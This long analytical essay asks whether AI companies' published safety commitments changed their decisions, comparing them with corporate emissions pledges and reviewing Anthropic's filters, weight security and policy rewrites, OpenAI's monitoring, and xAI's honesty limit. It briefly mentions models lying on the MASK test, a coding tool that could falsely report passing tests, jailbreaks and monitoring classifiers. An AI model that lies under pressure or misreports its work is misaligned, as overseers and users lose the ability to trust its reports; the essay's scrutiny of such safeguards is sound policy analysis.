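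BP's production had fallen to about 2.4 million barrels a day by 2024, but this is poor evidence that the pledge worked. BP had agreed to sell its Alaskan oilfields in 2019, before it made the pledge, and the buyer kept pumping oil from them.

BP's spending is better evidence. It bought into offshore wind projects in the United States a month after announcing the targets, and went on to spend billions on cleaner businesses. Auchincloss's complaint that the company went too far also suggests that the 2020 plan had changed something, much as Karnofsky's regrets about security work suggest that Anthropic's old policy had. But the targets were only one part of the plan. Looney might have made the same investments without publishing any figures for 2030, and outsiders can't tell how much the figures added.

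The timing of BP's retreat fits the worry that commitments give way when the most is at stake. BP promised to produce less oil when oil was cheap, and began to back out once oil was very profitable. But it kept a smaller version of the promise for two more years and announced both changes openly. A simple count of met and missed targets in 2030 might leave BP out, because the original target will no longer exist.

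### Which pledges go with real cuts

The evidence that targets reduce emissions is strongest for targets on total emissions. Sun and colleagues cite Dahlmann and others, who found that these targets went with significant cuts. But companies that expect to shrink or modernise may be more willing to promise a cut in the total, so the targets may not have caused the cuts. A company that instead promises to cut emissions per dollar of sales by 40% can keep its promise while its total emissions rise by 20%, if its sales double. Bolton and Kacperczyk found no significant fall in emissions per dollar after companies made commitments, and they describe targets of this kind as mostly for show.

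Researchers disagree more about whether companies with later deadlines cut emissions less. In Bolton and Kacperczyk's draft, they made smaller cuts. Dahlmann and others found that later deadlines went with significant cuts, and Kacperczyk's slides show companies with later deadlines falling less far behind schedule. But a company with 30 years to halve its emissions needs to cut less each year than one with ten, so it can stay closer to schedule while cutting less. The stronger argument for an early deadline is that the managers who made the promise may still be at the company when it falls due.

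Approval by an outside body has done less than its supporters hoped. SBTi checks whether a target is ambitious enough, but not how the company will reach it. Sun and colleagues found no clear effect from approved targets overall, and no improvement among the heaviest emitters in each industry. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account* argues that the present system "rewards ambition over action" and gives companies credit for targets full of loopholes. Outside checks on the cuts themselves might work better, but these studies did not test that.

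Specific spending plans are a promising sign that a company will cut emissions, though the evidence is indirect. Bauer and colleagues found that share prices rose when companies pledged to invest in cleaner technology, but did not rise significantly when companies gave no details of how they would cut emissions. Investors evidently believed the first group more. They may have been right, but share prices reflect only what investors expect companies to do.

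### From tonnes of carbon to dangerous models

An AI company's promise to withhold a model that can help make biological weapons until a particular filter works is like a target for total emissions, because it gives outsiders a fixed standard to hold the company to. A promise only that its model will add little to the danger from models already available is more like a target for emissions per dollar of sales. The company can keep that promise while the total danger grows, just as a company that doubles its sales can meet a per-dollar target while emitting more.

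The 320 missing targets are a reason to keep old promises on public record, as Anthropic does with its safety goals. AI companies would also find it harder to drop a promise unnoticed, because only about a dozen have published safety policies and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 got far more attention than almost any missed emissions target. Breaking a promise would therefore probably hurt a leading AI company more than it hurt most of the companies that Lu and colleagues studied.

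The way researchers judge emissions pledges is much harder to apply to AI companies. An AI company has no yearly total of harm that should go down, and a year without a catastrophe may mean that its safeguards worked or that nobody tried to get past them. Outsiders can check whether it ran the tests it promised, hired security staff or installed a filter, but these are closer to the planning practices that Dietz and Hastreiter scored than to emissions. Companies in their study got better at planning without a clear fall in emissions, so a more thorough safety policy is only weak evidence of a safer model.

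Partial success can also be worth less for AI safety commitments than for emissions pledges. A company that makes 80% of its promised emissions cut delivers roughly 80% of the benefit. An AI company that protects nine models properly and rushes out the tenth may have done most of what it promised, but if the tenth can help somebody start a pandemic, protecting the other nine does little to reduce that danger.

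Even with yearly measurements from 906 companies, Dietz and Hastreiter could not distinguish a modest cut in emissions from none. Running the same statistics on a dozen AI developers will not give a clearer answer. We have to look for evidence in individual decisions and ask what a company was about to release, what it did instead, and whether it had any other reason to change its plans.

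## AI releases that safety commitments delayed or changed

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 is the best-documented case of a safety commitment changing a product. Anthropic had promised stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The promise also covered any model that Anthropic could not show to be well below this threshold.

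Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier Claude model on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some outside testers thought it was different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that requires ASL-3 protections. It added the protections anyway, and said it might remove them if more testing showed that the model didn't need them.

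### Filters against biological weapons

The main addition was a set of classifiers, which are AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, borderline uses it might allow, and clearly harmless uses, then generated examples of each. Anthropic also ran more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards to look for jailbreaks. It paid outsiders to report new jailbreaks and let some vetted organisations use the model without the blocking classifiers.

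Anthropic designed the classifiers to block long, detailed help with making a weapon, but not single facts that anyone can look up. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic described the extra computing power the filters needed as "moderate" and gave no figure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and others, 2025) had reported that a research version needed 23.7% more computing power to run and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260. Anthropic said it had significantly reduced mistaken refusals by the time of the release but acknowledged that the filters would still sometimes block legitimate questions.

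Karnofsky, who was working on the policy at Anthropic at the time, says the company would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very much like that policy. He is much less sure that the result was worth the effort.

Anthropic also released a second model that day, Claude Sonnet 4, without the ASL-3 protections, because its test results were not close to the threshold. If Anthropic had added the filters only to please customers, it would probably have put them on both models or neither. Fear of lawsuits could also explain the difference, since a weaker model is less likely to help anyone build a weapon. But the policy better explains the timing, because a company worried only about lawsuits would have less reason to filter every conversation before anyone could show that the stronger model was dangerous.

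The commitment doesn't seem to have delayed Opus 4. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, Anthropic saw that later models might need the protections and decided to prepare them. They were ready when Opus 4 was, so Anthropic didn't have to choose between keeping its commitment and launching on time.

### The security standard that Anthropic narrowed

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect the model's weights from theft, and here the evidence is weaker. Anthropic narrowed this requirement in a version of the policy that took effect on May 14, eight days before the release. The policy still covered criminal hackers, terrorist groups and employees without access to the relevant systems. But it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", the employees best placed to steal a model, whom Anthropic defined as people who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could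 request temporary access.

If Anthropic had not narrowed the standard, it would have had to either show that it could stop these employees, find an equally good stopgap, or delete the weights.

The change has a reasonable defence. Karnofsky says that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought that even a skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had always understood the standard less strictly. If they were right, Anthropic was clarifying its promise. But it had known since February that it might soon need these protections, and it published the clarification with about a week to go, so on this point it adjusted the promise to fit the release.

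Anthropic still introduced more than 100 new security controls. They included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights, so that stealing such large files would take longer. Employees also had to give a reason and get a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5% to 10% of its staff to work on security or related jobs, and it reported that 5.2% did.

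Some of this would have happened without the policy, since Anthropic had written about requiring a second person's approval in July 2023, two months before it published its first safety policy. The limits on data flow more likely resulted from the commitment. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met the less strict reading of the standard even without those limits, so the company seems to have been aiming for more than it finally promised.

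### OpenAI's first High-capability release in biology

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as OpenAI's first model with High capability in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called its decision a precaution.

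To meet its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model then judged whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI could also suspend users who kept making dangerous requests. There is no sign that these measures delayed the release. They would have required more computing and annoyed biologists, but outsiders don't know how large these effects were.

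The commitment's effect is harder to judge at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI had warned in June that it expected its coming models to reach the High level, which suggests it was preparing to meet its own rule. But in April it had already put a biology monitor on two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, without classing either as High. It may have been practicing for when a model reached that level, or it may have wanted a monitor regardless of the rule. Anthropic had also just released Opus 4 with filters, and OpenAI might have looked careless without them.

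No OpenAI insider has given an account as detailed as Karnofsky's. OpenAI would probably have shipped some biology safeguards without the framework, but the framework probably made them more thorough.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic held a model back for much longer in 2026, but its safety policy didn't require this. Before staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, Anthropic was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never run such a check before. The model turned out to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

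On April 7 Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get access to Mythos, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* listed Apple, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. By June the company planned to expand the group to around 200, according to 9to5Mac (2026). On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A weaker model answered requests that looked dangerous.

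In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that its decision to withhold general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This is an unusually direct statement about whether a policy caused a decision. It is believable because Anthropic could have presented the decision as a success for its policy but didn't.

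The policy may still have had an indirect effect. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised to assess models' hacking ability and to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models that were good at it, although hacking was not one of the capability thresholds. The same version listed switching to a weaker model as a possible stopgap when a safeguard wasn't ready. Anthropic used both methods in 2026, after it replaced that policy. Staff may have had these plans ready because of the earlier commitment, or they may have chosen the obvious methods.

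In late May, Anthropic said that models this capable "require stronger cyber safeguards before they can be generally released". In the same announcement, it said it was making swift progress and planned to release them soon, and it did so about two weeks later. A condition announced that late can't explain the wait since February.

Amodei puts the delay at about four months and says that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin reported. The release of Fable 5 came 105 days after the first internal use. Any model would have needed some of that time for testing and preparation, so the restriction added less than 105 days. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage for the partners and other participants, although providing that usage costs the company less than its sale price.

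### Other reasons to hold Mythos back

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that accusations that Anthropic was short of computing power had grown louder as its services became unreliable and outside analysts questioned whether Mythos was as great an advance as the company had suggested. Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

A shortage of computing power would explain why Anthropic offered the model to 50 organisations instead of millions of people, but not why the general release came with filters. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models still blocked most cybersecurity work in October, and it was still trying to reduce how many harmless programming requests they blocked. Security professionals had to apply for fuller access. If Anthropic had cared only about capacity,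 it could have charged more and left use unrestricted.

Liability and publicity are harder to dismiss as motives for withholding a model. A company whose model helped someone shut down a hospital could expect lawsuits and a political backlash. News that a company's latest model is too dangerous to sell may also improve its reputation for technical skill. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt thought the truth about Mythos probably lay between clever marketing and appropriate caution.

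Government pressure became visible only after the release. On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic shut down access to it and to the restricted Mythos 5 because the Trump administration had put export controls on both. According to Masnick, a jailbreak prompted the controls, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. Because the government caused this interruption, it isn't evidence that voluntary promises work. It also raises doubts about Anthropic's judgement that its safeguards were strong enough, though a single jailbreak doesn't show that they were worse than other companies'.

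Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. One answer is that Anthropic weighed the risk against other things, including revenue, and decided that the new safeguards had reduced it enough. That is different from giving safety absolute priority, but the company still accepted a delay. The delay gave defenders only a few months to fix software flaws, because by October Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting them.

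### The dispute with the defence department

In February 2026 the US defence department blacklisted Anthropic after "a bitter fight" (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026) over whether the department could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic had ruled out both uses and refused to drop the limits.

Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million that the department had awarded it in July 2025. Being blacklisted could cost it more, because other companies that work for the department might hesitate to use Claude. The dispute was still going on in July 2026, when a senior defence official publicly attacked the company.

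Anthropic would probably have kept the contract if it had dropped its limits on surveillance and weapons. We can be more confident than usual about this because the department, its customer, was asking it to remove them. The department claimed that the dispute had nothing to do with those limits. Platformer found this unconvincing, since the law does little to restrict such uses of AI and the department could have pushed Claude as far as it wanted without the limits.

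Whether publishing the limits mattered is less clear. Anthropic's leaders may object so strongly to these uses that they would have refused even in a private negotiation over a contract with no such terms. But they had told staff and the public where they stood, so giving in would have meant visibly breaking their word. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason contributed to the refusal.

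That same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. The company risked losing one customer and some political goodwill by keeping its limits on Claude's use, but it might eventually have lost its place among the leading developers if it had kept the pause pledge. The two decisions fit a company that will accept large but not unlimited losses to keep its commitments. They also fit Karnofsky's argument that the pause would have done little good, so the contrast does not prove that the size of the potential loss was decisive.

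### Amodei's nine costly decisions

Amodei cited several of these cases in October 2026 in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. The argument began with Anthropic's leaked draft law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, defending the draft as a translation of its existing ideas into legislative language. Calvin replied on October 19 that Anthropic was still not engaging with the central issue.

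Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, and Mowshowitz reproduces the list. Some were about speed, such as $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Others were about promises. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own, and had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding about models it used only internally.

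Two days later Amodei responded by listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included the biology filters, the Mythos delay and the clash with the defence department. He also cited Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, an essay on AI policy, its detailed safety reports, and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

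Amodei said Calvin's complaints about speed were about ordinary business, and he defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have better handled the draft law, a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked people, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for legitimate reasons other than safety. Even if all nine were sincere, the list is better evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices than that its commitments affect its decisions. Its safety policy clearly called for only two of them, the biology filters and the safety reports. The policy didn't require Anthropic to support SB 53 or give away stock, and Anthropic had said the policy didn't require the Mythos delay either. Amodei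 also chose the examples, and he naturally left out any occasion when Anthropic rejected a costly precaution.

Customer demand probably doesn't explain Anthropic's biology filters. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. But by the time he said this, the company had reasons besides its policy to keep them. It had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help with biological weapons, and had blocked what may have been real attempts at misuse. The policy probably better explains why Anthropic built the filters in 2025 than why it still had them in 2026.

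Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises standards for the whole industry. He says this works much better if the company is at the frontier. By that reasoning, Anthropic can give up part of a lead, as it says it did with Mythos, but always has an argument against any precaution that would make it lose the rest.

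### What Moonshot did without a threshold

If companies take similar precautions without having promised to, promises deserve less credit. To limit misuse, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing it in October 2026. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test. Moonshot appears to have done this without a published capability threshold that required it.

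Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone can download them and run the model without filters. Removing dangerous material from the training data is therefore one of the few protections a user can't switch off, though someone with enough skill could still train the model on the missing material.

Moonshot may have had reasons that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't, such as worries about how Chinese or American officials would react to a powerful hacking tool that anyone could download. Its decision also concerned hacking, so it isn't direct evidence of whether Anthropic would have built biology filters without a policy. But it shows that a company can give up some capability for safety even when no threshold requires it, as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

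In both of these hacking cases, the companies could measure the danger. Testers can watch a model break into a system, and Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws. In the biology cases, however, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could say whether its model was dangerous enough to need the filters. Without a rule written in advance, either company could have released its model as usual and waited for better evidence, which Anthropic still lacked nine months later. Under a threshold that applies whenever a company cannot rule out the danger, missing evidence no longer justifies releasing the model as usual. OpenAI's response to Astra suggests that such a rule can matter for hacking too.

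## Safety promises that AI companies dropped, missed or reinterpreted

In the cases of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra, companies did most of what they had promised. AI companies have also repealed promises, interpreted them narrowly and failed to keep them. Two groups of researchers have each scored many companies, and their results are a reasonable place to start, although neither group measured the effects of promises.

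### Scoring the industry

In July 2023 the White House got seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including to test their models, guard the models' weights and publicly report the models' capabilities. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each question if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

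The average score was 53%, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had had only five months to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the first six places, with at least 60% each. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero for security may mean that a company did nothing, or that it didn't want to tell hackers how it guards its models. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the 11 companies also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments come with progress reports, partly so that outsiders can tell whether companies changed what they did. The researchers' scores can't show this, because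 a company that would have hired outside testers anyway gets the same point as one that hired them because of its promise.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria and calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of what a typical framework lacks is therefore already in another company's framework. The gap was widest on governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where combining the best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

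All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. This makes their other promises harder to check, because nobody can show that a company took too much risk if it never set a limit.

A company could get a high score from Stelling and colleagues for a strict policy that it ignores. To find out whether promises constrain companies, we have to look at how particular promises affected what companies did before those promises failed.

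### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Stelling and colleagues noticed that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear reason. If a company keeps no list of changes, outsiders have trouble telling whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a promise. Anthropic keeps a list, so outsiders can follow what happened to its promises.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it admitted several small breaches. It had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models much less safe. In the same month, it relaxed two of the standards it had missed. It raised the permitted time between tests from three months to six and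 replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. It had reasons for both changes, such as avoiding rushed tests.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another promise, which was to define the tests for each level of danger by the time it built models at the level below. It now thought that dangerous abilities did not develop in distinct levels, so it promised only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

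The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would monitor a model's abilities during training. If the model became as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause training until that standard was in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such rule.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
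|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training, or withdraw a model, if required safeguards are missing | Promises to delay only in situations that depend on rivals |
| Security against theft by governments | A minimum requirement for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A written case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable | A requirement once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation to the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
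| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | A requirement | Still a requirement, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the weapons threshold | No longer in the policy |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards for new models | Risk Reports every three to six months, and public goals |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | The same check, plus reviews of some Risk Reports |

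Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also removed its references to hacking without explaining why. They suggest that the company may no longer have expected hacking to cause a catastrophe. The new policy took effect on February 24, the same day that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos. The old policy would not have required Anthropic to hold the model back, but it did commit the company to assessing the danger from hacking.

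Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and some of these changes made it stricter. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for reviews and approve outside reviewers. In July it promised to disclose whenever it cuts something from a public Risk Report. Other changes are harder to classify. In May Anthropic redefined its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. To reach it, a model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, rather than significantly help an expert team. But the damage the weapon could do now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, when it previously had to be far greater.

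One of the July changes weakened a check on Anthropic. The company had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic said it made the change because it had grown and some of the information was very sensitive. That is reasonable, but if these policies work mainly through employees who take them seriously, as Karnofsky thinks, it matters how many employees can see the full evidence.

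### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the requirements for more dangerous models. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible".

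Anthropic had never fully defined the protections for its higher levels, so it could have kept the pledge to pause in its policy and defined those protections to be easy to meet. The pledge would then have meant very little. Anthropic also described this option and said it had decided against it, since it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The company deserves some credit for that decision, because fewer people would have noticed the change and it would probably have faced less criticism.

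Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. He did not think it made sense to promise to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Neither Kaplan nor the company's announcement gave revenue as a reason. But a company that falls behind loses customers as well as influence, so Anthropic would have had reason to make this decision whether it was concerned about safety or profit. Amodei had acknowledged a week earlier that the company struggled to balance the two, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

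Anthropic's dispute with the defence department that month probably does little to explain the rewrite, because the dispute was not about the pledge to pause and Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite long before.

The promises Anthropic kept are some evidence about its motives. It promised to maintain its biology filters, which use computing power and annoy customers every day, but dropped obligations that had not yet cost it much and might soon have cost it a great deal. A company interested only in this year's profit would have dropped the filters and kept the other obligations. However, we would also expect Anthropic's choice from a company that keeps its promises until they become very expensive.

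The old policy led to many changes at Anthropic before the company repealed it, including filters on Opus 4 and limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. The pledge to pause never forced a long halt, and mainly affected the preparations people made to avoid one.

The most visible penalty for the repeal was criticism. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and the organisers of the statement in November cited the repeal. Yet the day after the statement appeared, Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale on record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. The company might have raised more money or hired better people if it had kept the pledge, but outsiders cannot observe any such loss.

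### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Karnofsky had worried in particular about the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had reached its current version of that threshold.

By then the definition had changed twice. In February the threshold was a model that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, not in how productive its researchers are. On July 8 it added that AI tools must make the overall pace much faster than before, not merely faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if other sources of progress slowed so much that AI would improve at half its usual speed without AI tools, tools that restored the usual speed would not meet the threshold, even though they had doubled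 the pace. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect when AI systems start rapidly improving themselves, and that a steady pace would not be a sign of this.

Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models as of July 15, a week after that change, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the researchers at both organisations who looked into it leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

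The result was close enough for small changes in the definition to matter. Anthropic's July revision made the threshold harder to reach in some circumstances, and it came a week before the date when the company had to judge its models. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4. Both changes have a reasonable defence, and it is unclear whether the earlier wording would have led to a different verdict in July. But a company that can change a threshold as it gets close will always face the suspicion that it did so to avoid reaching it.

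Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold on November 10, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders can't check the judgement because Anthropic did not let METR publish the forecasts for future models.

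Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to work it had mostly already planned, including ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of how Claude behaves, and externally reviewed reports on all of it. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to have that security ready in time without something close to a pause.

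The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold concerned what a particular model could do. The day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. But under the old policy Anthropic would have had to show that the model was well below the threshold, which would have been difficult after the August figures. So the old policy would probably have required far more of Anthropic in November 2026 than the new one did, unless the company had used the escape clause.

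Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced the delay in its latest training that Eadicicco reported. Amodei said that no specific concern had prompted the delay, which suggests that it was not a response to the filing. The delay was also much shorter than the halt that Karnofsky had expected under the old policy.

### xAI's honesty limit

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, published a risk management framework in August 2025 that contained an unusually precise promise. It would deploy its systems only if they lied less than half the time on a test called MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. By xAI's own measurement, it lied about 72% of the time.

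xAI's explanation was in effect that people would use this model for programming and not as a general assistant, so its score on the test mattered less. There is something to this, because a programmer rarely asks a coding tool for its opinions. But xAI had not set coding models apart when it wrote the limit, and honesty matters in programming too. A coding tool that falsely reports that its work has passed every test can do a lot of damage.

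Anthropic published a new policy when it no longer wanted to follow the old one. xAI kept the wording of its promise but interpreted it more narrowly. Anyone who read only xAI's framework would have thought the limit still applied to every release, and no new version drew attention to the change. This makes reinterpreting a promise easier than repealing it, and it leaves critics with less to cite.

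Profit is a plausible motive. AI companies were competing hard for programmers' business, and xAI temporarily offered the model free through popular coding tools, which suggests it wanted to gain users quickly. Carelessness is another plausible explanation, since the people who released the model may have paid little attention to a policy that was barely a week old.

The limit had little time to change anything, and it was not demanding. Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, already met it while lying a little over 40% of the time on the same test. The promise may still have led xAI to test its coding model and publish an embarrassing result, without which nobody outside the company would have known about the breach. xAI faced no obvious consequences apart from complaints by people who follow these policies closely.

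### Safety reports that came late or not at all

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, the kind of safety report it had published for most of its major models. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model.

Whether this broke a promise depends on the wording. OpenAI had agreed with the White House to report publicly on the abilities, limits and safety tests of its important new models. But as Wang and colleagues explain, the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September 2023 version covered only those more powerful than the company's own best. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models than GPT-4.1, so it could fairly argue that it had made no written promise about this one. People who expected a report with every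 major release were relying more on OpenAI's past practice than on its commitments.

Google had a weaker excuse for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report. It introduced the model in March 2025 as its most intelligent, so the same commitments clearly covered it. Google described the first release as experimental and published a short report about three weeks later. The commitments set no clear deadline for reports, so this too was arguably not a breach, but a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model.

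Large profits probably don't explain these lapses. Writing a report costs very little compared with training a model, though the tests behind it take time and the results can be embarrassing. If companies broke promises only when a lot of money was at stake, we would expect them to keep cheap ones like this. A busy company may neglect a promise simply because nobody is responsible for keeping it.

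The promise may not have been the reason for the reports. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments. Both lapses came after the period that Wang and colleagues studied, so they did not affect OpenAI's top score.

The criticism had some effect. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1, and said it would publish such results more often. Criticism is a small penalty for breaking a promise, but safety reports are also cheap to produce, so a small penalty may be enough to get companies to publish them.

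### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

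It is hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short because the promise was ambiguous. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, or 20 units in total over four years, which is 5 a year. If the company's supply grew to 1,000 units a year, 5 units would be 0.5% of it. The four years also run until July 2027, so strictly speaking, OpenAI still had time to catch up when it disbanded the team.

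OpenAI did not publicly rely on any of this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said that other research groups would carry on the work, but it did not publish how much the team had received.

Commercial pressure is easier to see in this failure than in the others. A chip that runs safety experiments can't serve paying customers or train the next product at the same time, and demand for ChatGPT was growing fast. But Leike had just left after a disagreement with the company's leaders, and some of Fortune's sources may have shared his view. Office politics may also have played a part. Sutskever, who led the team, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman was back within days.

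The pledge probably achieved something before it failed. The team published research on how a weaker AI system might supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI funded $10 million in grants for outside researchers. The company might have done some of this without promising a specific amount of computing power. But the public promise was also a way to recruit people who could have worked elsewhere, and they produced research even if OpenAI did not deliver the computing power as promised.

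Those people could also punish OpenAI for breaking its promise, which the public could not. They knew how much computing power they had asked for and how much they had received, and their skills were valuable to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

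## Whether conditional promises hold when rivals do not reciprocate

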